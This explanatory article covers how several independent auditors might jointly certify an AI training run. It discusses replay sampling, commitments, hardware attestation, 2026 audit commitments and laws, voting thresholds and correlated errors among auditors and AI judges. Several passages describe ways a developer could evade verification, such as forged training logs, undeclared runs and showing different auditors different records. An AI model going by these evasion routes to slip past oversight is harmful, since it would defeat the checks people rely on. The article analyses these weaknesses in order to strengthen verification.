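# Multi-party attestation of AI training: whether several independent auditors can jointly certify a training run, and how many must agree

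## What it means for several auditors to certify a training run

In multi-party attestation of AI training, several organisations each check how a developer trained an AI model, and a certificate is issued only if a set number of them approve. For the most capable models, this so far exists only as designs, prototypes and proposals.

Suppose a developer says it trained a new language model from random starting values, on a listed dataset, with code it is willing to show, using 10,000 chips for 90 days. It asks seven organisations to confirm this, including two audit firms, some university laboratories, a standards body and a government institute. Each one that agrees signs an attestation, a statement in its own name that a specific claim about the training run is true. The training run is certified if at least five of the seven sign. How strongly those signatures support the developer's claims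 depends first on what the seven organisations can check.

### What a training run leaves behind

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a training run is the computation that produces them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, describe the procedure in the form that most checking schemes assume. The weights begin at random values, or at the values of an earlier model. At each step the software takes a small batch of training examples, measures how badly the model predicts them (the loss), and works out in which direction to move every weight to reduce that loss (the gradient). It then moves the weights a little:

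W_new = W_old − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A large run takes thousands or millions of steps. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the order of the batches matters, and a change early in the run affects every later step.

Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state at one moment. A full record also includes the list of examples in each batch, the settings and the random seed. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar list of what a developer must declare before anyone else can repeat the work, including the numerical format. The developer supplies all of these records, but electricity use, traffic between chips and the memories of staff are harder for it to fabricate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower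 programmes and staff interviews among six approaches to verification, alongside chip features and sensors.

### Three claims an auditor might sign

The most concrete claim is that the developer ran the declared computation, for example that these weights came from 500,000 steps over this dataset with this code. This claim is either true or false. Two auditors who repeat the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint should get nearly the same numbers, and if they do not, they can look for the reason.

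A much harder claim is that the developer ran nothing undeclared, such as another run above an agreed size on its chips between March and June. Repeating the declared run cannot establish this, because its record contains no information about other runs. Auditors instead have to account for how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues split the problem into unreported use of known data centres and the existence of hidden ones. For known data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that fingerprint all traffic on every cable to the outside world, so that an auditor can later demand the records behind any fingerprint. This is meant to stop the results of a secret run from leaving the building through those cables. The design does not directly prevent the run itself, and it relies on physical monitoring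 to rule out undeclared cables. Several auditors can compare fingerprints and still all miss the same undeclared cable.

The broadest claim is that the developer's safety practice is adequate, for example that it tested thoroughly enough before release whether the model could help with biological weapons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many of the relevant details need expert judgement to interpret. Auditors can rerun some of the developer's safety tests and compare scores, but there is no reference value for "thoroughly enough", so two competent auditors can disagree about it without either having made a mistake. A vote among them then pools opinions rather than catching errors. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that even perfect proof that a model meets a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger.

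Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can correctly find a company's flagship model well controlled while leaving a riskier internal model unexamined. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower two, the only ones they considered feasible in the near term, auditors cannot detect undisclosed training runs. At the third, auditors could find major undisclosed runs if chip use were adequately accounted for and at least one auditor were honest and competent. At the fourth, which requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies, auditors would detect even fairly small ones. In January 2026 the group thought the top two levels might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

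A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the scheme's weakest point. Even if five auditors correctly certify the declared computation, the developer could still have carried out a second run in secret.

### Fixing the record: commitments and Merkle trees

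Auditors usually arrive after the training run, so they need to know that the developer has not changed its records since. The standard tool for this is a commitment, which the developer makes by running a file through a hash function. The function turns a file of any size into a short string, which the developer publishes while keeping the file private. When the developer later gives the file to an auditor, the auditor recomputes the string and checks it against the published one. A match shows that the file has not changed since the string was published, because nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string.

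A Merkle tree does this for many files at once. The developer hashes every checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a checkpoint was in the record, the developer supplies it and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, about twenty hashes for a million checkpoints. If all seven auditors hold the same root, a developer that shows different records to different auditors will fail at least one auditor's comparison with the root.

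A commitment fixes a record, but a developer can commit to an invented one. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) shows that this problem extends to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting in a simulated environment. An intact chain of hashes establishes that nobody altered the record, and an exact replay of the recorded moves establishes that the environment can regenerate it, but even together they do not establish that the claimed training procedure produced it.

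### Replaying samples

In a replay, an auditor loads a checkpoint, runs the recorded batches through the declared code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Replaying everything would cost about as much as the original run, so auditors sample. If the developer falsified a share q of the segments, then s random replays catch at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)^s

If a tenth of the segments are falsified, replaying 50 at random catches at least one of them 99.5% of the time, but if only one of 2,000 segments is falsified, the chance of catching it is 2.5%. Cankaya and colleagues report that 3,200 random checks of data-centre traffic detect misreporting that affects 0.1% of records with about 96% confidence, which agrees with the same arithmetic. These figures assume that the developer commits to its records before it learns which ones the auditors will open.

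Seven auditors who each draw their own 50 segments raise that 2.5% to about 16%. But if the bad segment is found, probably only one auditor will have found it, and a rule that counts five approvals out of seven would certify the run anyway. Extra auditors therefore help with rare falsifications only if the one who finds a mismatch can prove it to the rest.

### Why honest replays differ

Rounding makes a mismatch harder to prove. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), a graphics chip (GPU) may split a sum across thousands of lanes and combine the parts in its own order, while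 an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. The number of chips also matters, because it changes how the software divides each sum. These differences grow over a run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two runs of the same configuration that differ only in these effects end with meaningfully different models.

Auditors can replay short segments and accept any result within a tolerance. However, a dishonest developer could exploit the tolerance, and honest auditors with different hardware may disagree about whether a result falls within it. The alternative is to remove the variation between hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and shared the rounding decisions with the auditor.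 They replicated training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, on models of 23 million and 117 million parameters.

Exact replay has since extended well beyond small models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 with a frontier training system that is deterministic from end to end, though this by itself does not guarantee the same result on another make of chip. *OPEN-1B* provides software that lets anyone check any step of its pretraining run on NVIDIA GPUs, common processors or Apple computers. *CertiSum* (2026) aims for identical results across vendors and chip layouts when training in a four-bit number format. Where replay is exact, any other auditor can confirm a mismatch, so the auditors have much less need to vote.

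### Hardware attestation

Auditors can also rely on the chip that did the work. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurement with a key that nobody should be able to extract. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current version, in which a remote party checks signed reports from both the processor and the GPU, and the chain of signatures ends at the manufacturer.

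An auditor who accepts a hardware manufacturer's signature adds that manufacturer to its trusted computing base, the hardware and software it must rely on for its own check to be sound. Seven auditors who all accept one manufacturer's signature share a single point of failure. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), who ran safety tests inside enclaves, note in *Attestable Audits* that the parties could repeat each step on several manufacturers' hardware and later choose which result to believe. This weakens confidentiality, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model.

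The technique is less mature for training. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, used security chips to bind declared code and data to the resulting weights, but only for fine-tuning, the short additional training of an existing model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the organisers of a research meeting in May 2026, says that current enclaves typically do not suit large-scale training and give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. That limited protection is a serious weakness when the developer keeps the machines in its own building.

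### From proof-of-learning to the present

The current method of logging a training run so that someone else can replay parts of it comes from Jia and colleagues, who designed it in 2021 for ownership disputes and outsourced computation. The developer saves a checkpoint every few steps, together with the batch lists and signed fingerprints of the data. The auditor replays the largest changes between checkpoints, on the reasoning that honest updates tend to be small, and accepts results within a set distance of the logged checkpoints. Forging such a log was supposed to take at least as much computation as training.

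Shavit (2023) reports in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that later researchers built false logs that passed verification. Su and colleagues think one weakness is that the check reduces a whole segment to a single distance and allows a generous margin. Shavit adds that Jia and colleagues guarded against a cheat who wants to save computing power, whereas a developer hiding a forbidden run might willingly use twice as much to forge its record.

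Shavit proposed monitoring the chips. Built-in software would save a fingerprint of the weights in each chip's memory at random moments, the developer would keep a training record to explain every fingerprint, and governments would track who owns which chips. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end, they would need 771 inspections a year at a developer with 100,000 chips. Covering an assumed ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. These estimates assume a test for forged training records, which Shavit lists as an open problem.

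*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a partial method for verifying a model's training data. The developer commits to a random seed in advance. A model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the auditor can check a checkpoint for traces of its latest batches. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, but Su and colleagues have since evaded the method in at least one setting.

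Newer designs refine the logging. *Training Witnesses* (2026) streams a certificate to the auditor during training, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed measurements of each step to decide which groups of segments to sample. Experts still disagree widely about the hardware route. For checks between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* records estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

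### One verdict, several reports, or permission in advance

Nearly all of this work deals with one developer and one auditor. Joint certification adds a rule, fixed beforehand, for combining several auditors' findings on the same claim into one verdict. Seven auditors could instead issue separate reports, but these may address different claims at different dates, and the reader has to combine them. Brundage and colleagues also describe a lead auditor who hires specialist subcontractors. This adds expertise, but one organisation is still responsible for the conclusion.

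*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists approval before a run separately from the auditing of declared runs afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) collects proposals in which a large run can start only once all the required parties have signed. Those parties are approving a plan, so a developer could obtain every signature and then train on different data.

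## Current practice: each AI company hires its own auditor

As of December 2026, six large AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The companies' promise does not include a second auditor or a rule for combining the findings of several.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements.

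Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, paying particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems found. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and oversees the fixes.

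The company therefore chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Mascellino does not mention any duty to publish the findings or send them to the government.

Such an audit covers the developer's safety practices. It would not establish that the developer ran the training computation it declared, or that it ran no others. For example, an auditor could correctly conclude that a company's monitoring worked throughout a training run without checking which data the model was trained on.

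The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company then agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies are the same as in September, except that SpaceX is listed instead of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

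A company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably test against. Each company also sets its own standards, so a company with easy standards and one with demanding standards can both receive a favourable report. The commitments would also allow all six companies to hire the same firm, and a flaw in that firm's methods could then affect every audit.

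A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines faces no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor, which first reported the dates, as calling the accord nonbinding. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism and reports Trump's remark that it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. The signatories left open the possibility of its measures eventually becoming law.

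### What the laws require

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. This requirement improves on the accord's open-ended audit because a developer cannot comply by hiring a firm and leaving the audit unfinished, but each annual audit still provides only one auditor's opinion.

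New York and California rely mainly on disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so a company that used none can comply by disclosing that.

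These duties still help an auditor. It can test the company against its published framework, and protected whistleblowers may supply evidence that the company would not. For example, Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack. An auditor that only tested the finished model would have had no reason to come across those emails.

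In Congress, proposals for independent checking have so far not got past the bill stage. The discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections, and another part on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. A later bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text is dated 22 July, includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

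By 2028, a large developer could be audited under both the accord and Illinois law, and tested by a government institute. However, the same firm might carry out both audits.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can mean two weeks of testing or years of access to a company's records. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), partly so that readers could tell which kind of audit had taken place.

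An AAL-1 audit is time-limited and focuses on particular AI systems. The auditors see some non-public information but depend heavily on what the company tells them. This is close to the better outside evaluations that AI companies already commission. An AAL-2 audit takes longer and goes deeper into the company's internal information, so the auditors can check more of what an AAL-1 team would accept on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

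AAL-3 audits are meant to hold up even when a company is actively trying to deceive its auditors. They require evidence the company cannot easily fake, including an account of how it used its chips. At AAL-4, auditors check continuously, and the assurance is supposed to be strong enough for rival states to rely on in a treaty.

The accord calls for an independent assessment of whether controls work, but the reported commitments set no minimum access or duration, so it does not correspond to any of these levels. An audit at the lowest level would seem to satisfy the commitments, and something weaker might too.

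Only AAL-4 calls for several audit teams. AAL-3 relies on at least one auditor being honest and competent, rather than on a majority vote. This works only if that auditor can act on its findings or at least publish them. Under a five-of-seven rule, the other auditors could certify the run over its objection.

### Several evaluators, no joint verdict

Separate organisations already test the same model. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which gives the results of each institute's own tests, run before the model's release. They did not vote on whether the model was safe, and there was no certificate for either to withhold.

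If two teams with different test questions and different software reach similar estimates of a model's hacking ability, the result is less likely to come from a mistake in one team's set-up than if only one team had tested the model. If the teams disagree, readers can see the disagreement, which a joint verdict might hide, but the developer can quote the more flattering result.

Most of this work examines the finished model rather than the training run. The evaluators ask the model questions, give it tasks and try to break its safeguards. A company could lie about the training data, or about which earlier model supplied the starting weights, without affecting any of the evaluators' scores.

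One partial exception is the work of METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided. For *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR asked OpenAI for background information, including facts about the model's training, because some kinds of training could make the test results misleading. METR relied on OpenAI's answers and did not replay any of the training or inspect the logs, so the evaluation fell short of attesting to the training run.

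Governments in different countries may also find it harder to test the same model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes an unpublished federal framework for AI models. One open question is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, which would end the clearest existing case of two governments checking the same system before release.

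### What "independent" means

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments but does not establish who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour.

Several of the weaknesses Desai identifies would remain even if the auditor were honest. The company might negotiate a narrow scope, so that the auditor reports accurately on the controls it saw while the main risk lies elsewhere. The auditor might have helped design the controls it now assesses. The company might also dispute a serious finding and press the auditor to soften it. The proposed remedies include disclosing commercial relationships before the work begins, setting minimum qualifications, and having someone independent review the audit's quality.

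Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules on accreditation and qualifications. But anyone can check the published commitments and see that they lack the listed definitions. It is less clear that accreditation would close these gaps, because an accredited firm can still depend on the company it audits for its next contract. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat under-reported emissions under the same arrangement.

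Similar doubts apply to evaluations that a company permits voluntarily. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (October 2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models would create meaningful oversight. An evaluator that is legally separate from a developer may still need the developer's permission to see anything, and the developer can decide who gets access and how much.

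Adding auditors would solve only part of this problem. If a company selects and pays five firms and shows them all the same limited evidence, their agreement does little to answer Desai's objections. A second auditor would answer them better if someone else appointed it and it had its own right to see the company's records.

An auditor can also depend on a company's technology. Nvidia is one of the six companies that must hire an auditor, and it makes the chips whose signatures hardware attestation often relies on. An auditor that used hardware attestation to check a model trained by Nvidia would be trusting the company under audit, even if it had no financial ties to Nvidia.

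### Why start with one auditor

There is still a reasonable case for starting with one auditor, because few organisations have all the necessary skills. Desai thinks an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, and assurance professionals, who know how to assess controls and evidence. One current attempt to combine these skills pairs SOC 2, an established process in which accountants examine a company's controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes technical retesting every quarter. If one competent team is hard to assemble, requiring several auditors could produce one good audit and a few approvals from firms that contributed little.

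Secrecy is another reason. A serious audit may need access to unreleased models, security plans and training records, and each additional organisation with that access is another place they can leak from. Cost also matters, particularly for smaller developers. Desai warns that an assurance process they can't afford would leave gaps across the market, and requiring several full audits would multiply the expense.

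Several auditors would also have little to agree on yet, because they have no common standard. One might assess whether a company followed its own policy and another whether the policy was good, so counting their votes would mean little. A first round of single audits could show which questions auditors can answer consistently and what evidence they need.

These reasons carry more weight for audits of safety practice than for checks on a declared computation.

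Where exact replay is possible, the claim is already precise, and a second auditor can check a sample of the first auditor's work without repeating the whole audit.

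## How many auditors must agree, and what happens when they err together

When several auditors check the same claim about a training run, someone has to decide in advance how many must approve it. Some auditors may be corrupt, meaning that they will sign a statement they know to be false or withhold a signature they owe. Others may be honest but miss something. A well-chosen threshold protects against a few corrupt auditors, but it protects against honest mistakes only if the auditors make different ones. Evidence from software and AI suggests that they often make the same ones.

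### Corrupt auditors and the two-thirds rule

Let n be the number of auditors, f the largest number that might be corrupt, and k the number of approvals a certificate needs. Assume for now that honest auditors never make mistakes.

If the developer's claim is false, only corrupt auditors will sign it. They cannot produce a certificate by themselves as long as

k ≥ f + 1

If the claim is true, every honest auditor signs it. That gives n − f signatures even if all the corrupt auditors refuse or stay silent, which is enough as long as

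k ≤ n − f

Some value of k satisfies both conditions only if f + 1 is no larger than n − f, so n must be at least 2f + 1, which means most of the auditors must be honest. With seven auditors, a four-of-seven rule can tolerate three corrupt ones.

A simple majority can let a developer obtain two valid certificates for the same run. Suppose four of seven auditors must sign, and the developer keeps two versions of its training record. It shows version A to three honest auditors and version B to three other honest auditors, and the seventh auditor is corrupt and signs both. Each version now has four signatures, so the developer can show each regulator the certificate it will like better, even though six of the seven auditors reported honestly on the record they saw.

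To close this gap, the rule has to force any two groups of signers to overlap. Two groups of k auditors, drawn from the same n, have at least 2k − n members in common. If that number is greater than f, at least one common member is honest and would not have signed two conflicting records. The condition is therefore

2k − n > f

Since k can be at most n − f, the left-hand side can be at most n − 2f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. This means fewer than a third of the auditors can be corrupt. With the minimum number of auditors, 2f + 1 must agree, which is just over two-thirds. A five-of-seven rule fits this exactly for two corrupt auditors, because any two groups of five share at least three members.

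| Rule | Corrupt auditors needed to certify a falsehood | Needed to block a true certificate | Needed to allow two conflicting certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The two-thirds rule comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some are traitors. Computer scientists still use "Byzantine" for a faulty participant that may do anything, including telling different people different things. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with ordinary messages, reaching agreement despite m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals in total.

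In the smallest case, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. The first hears "attack" from the commander, then hears from the second that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. A developer that shows two auditors different records puts them in the same position.

Signatures solve this problem. If the commander has to sign every order, the second lieutenant can show the signed "retreat" to prove what the commander sent. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable signed messages, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. This assumes that messages arrive and that a general notices when one is missing.

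Computer networks often cannot guarantee that, so practical systems keep the 3f + 1 rule even with signatures. Harvard's *PBFT*, a teaching page on one such system, gives an example with seven servers, two of them faulty, and a threshold of five. One honest server collects five approvals for a value but cannot tell the others. They assume it has failed and could settle on a different value, with some honest servers now approving the new one. The servers must therefore confirm to each other that they have seen enough approvals before they treat any value as settled.

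Auditors of a training run work over weeks and can talk to each other. A simple majority is therefore usually enough, provided the developer publishes a single signed commitment to its record and every auditor's signature refers to that commitment. The developer then cannot show two groups different records without someone noticing.

A certificate needs the stronger two-thirds property when the people relying on it, such as two rival governments, may never compare their copies. It also needs this property when a conflicting certificate could do damage before anyone noticed the conflict, for example by permitting a model's release. The overlap argument still holds only if honest auditors never support two versions of the record, so if a developer corrects its record, the auditors should withdraw the old certificate before they sign a new one.

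A corrupt auditor that signs two conflicting records leaves evidence. Only that auditor could have made the signatures, so anyone who obtains both certificates can identify it. The risk of being identified may deter an established audit firm more than an organisation with little reputation to lose.

### Seven honest auditors who can miss things

Suppose all seven auditors are honest, the developer has broken the rules, and each auditor has a 10% chance of missing the violation. Under a five-of-seven rule, the developer gets a false certificate if at least five auditors miss it.

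Suppose first that their errors are independent, so that one auditor's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. There are 21 ways to choose which five auditors miss the violation, and the other two must catch it:

Exactly five miss it: 21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 = 0.00017

Exactly six miss it: 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 = 0.000006

All seven miss it: 0.1^7 = 0.0000001

The total is about 0.00018, or 0.02%.

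Suppose instead that half of each auditor's misses have one shared cause, such as a bug in replay software that all seven use. With probability 0.05, the bug hides the violation from everyone and all seven approve. The rest of the time, each auditor misses the violation independently with a probability of about 0.053, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. The chance of five or more independent misses is then only about 0.000008, so the probability of a false certificate is

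0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.05

The risk has risen nearly 300-fold, from 0.02% to 5%. Someone who tested the auditors one at a time would see no difference, because each still misses 10% of violations.

Auditors can also refuse a developer that has kept the rules. Suppose each does so wrongly 5% of the time, again independently. Under five-of-seven, the developer loses its certificate if three or more refuse:

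Nobody refuses: 0.95^7 = 0.698

One refuses: 7 × 0.05 × 0.95^6 = 0.257

Two refuse: 21 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^5 = 0.041

These add up to 0.996, which leaves a false refusal rate of about 0.4%. Under a seven-of-seven rule, one refusal is enough to block certification, so the rate is 1 − 0.698, or about 30%.

| Rule | False certification, independent errors | False certification, half of misses shared | False refusal, independent errors |
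|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 5% | 4% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 5% | 30% |

Raising the threshold does almost nothing to reduce the risk from the shared bug, but it makes false refusals much more common. In this example, using seven auditors instead of one halves the risk of a false certificate, and no threshold can remove the remaining risk. Having some auditors use different software would help more. If only four of the seven used the faulty program, the risk under five-of-seven would fall to about 1.4%, because at least one of the other three would also have to miss the violation.

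Corruption and honest error also compound each other. If two of the seven auditors are corrupt, only three of the five honest ones have to miss a violation for the group to issue a false certificate. Even with independent errors, this happens 0.9% of the time, about fifty times as often as with seven honest auditors. A threshold chosen only to outnumber the corrupt auditors is therefore too low if the honest ones can make mistakes.

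### The jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for adding auditors is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each auditor is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three auditors and 99.7% with seven.

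If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority worse. This can easily happen in a training audit, because auditors check only samples. In the earlier example, where each auditor replays 50 of 2,000 segments and only one is falsified, a single auditor would certify the run 97.5% of the time and a five-of-seven panel 99.95% of the time. Voting suits questions that most auditors can be expected to get right, so it is a poor way to detect a rare falsification.

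If errors are correlated, the benefit of extra voters runs out early. With the shared bug, a majority is wrong at least 5% of the time whether there are seven auditors or seven hundred. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a formula from survey sampling:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two auditors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In the shared-bug example φ is about 0.47, so the seven auditors are equivalent to roughly 1.8 independent ones. Adding more auditors of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.1.

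### Twenty-seven programs, written separately

Nobody has measured φ for joint certification of frontier training runs, because no such certification has taken place. The best-known evidence on experts working separately comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority's answer. The method's expected reliability depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

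Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more, comparing its 241 outputs each time with those of a heavily tested reference program.

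Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since they had refined it after an earlier experiment. The students had misunderstood the same things. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail once a computer rounds the numbers. Auditors deciding how much rounding error to accept in a replay could share a similar misconception. Shared faults turned up at both universities,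 even though they were on opposite sides of the country.

Voting still reduced failures, but by far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson later reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. With independent failures, the majority would have failed about once.

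### The argument over the experiment

The reply responded to criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They had argued that the experiment used a small problem, inadequate testing and a casual development process, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had given different results.

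Knight and Leveson answered that those experiments had never tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. A later NASA study also rejected independence. It used programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The NASA study makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students. It is less clear how far the result applies to large systems written by professionals, although one participant with more than ten years' experience made faults that coincided with those of a student with no experience.

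In one of the critics' experiments, the specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the programs could be compared along the way. Knight and Leveson argued that this made the programs too similar to protect against each other's design errors. Joint certification has the same difficulty. Auditors must answer the same question for their votes to be counted together, but if a common manual also prescribes the sampling method, the software and the tolerance, a flaw in the manual affects all of them. It seems safer to standardise the claim and let each auditor choose its own method.

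### When the auditors use AI

Auditors who must check millions of lines of code and logs will probably use AI models to read them. If each auditor picks a different model, the models might make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after allowing for both. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An auditor that uses models from two suppliers for diversity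 could therefore get almost the same errors from both.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even when Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. If several auditors grade a developer's safety tests with models similar to the developer's own, their errors may therefore all favour the developer.

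Kohli's nine models, from seven developers, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. The panel scored 72.0%, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best model beat the panel.

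The correct answer to some of these items is debatable, which could exaggerate the errors. But Kohli got an effective number of 2.0 independent judges on another task with fixed answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges, so human reviewers seem to add more variety than another model would.

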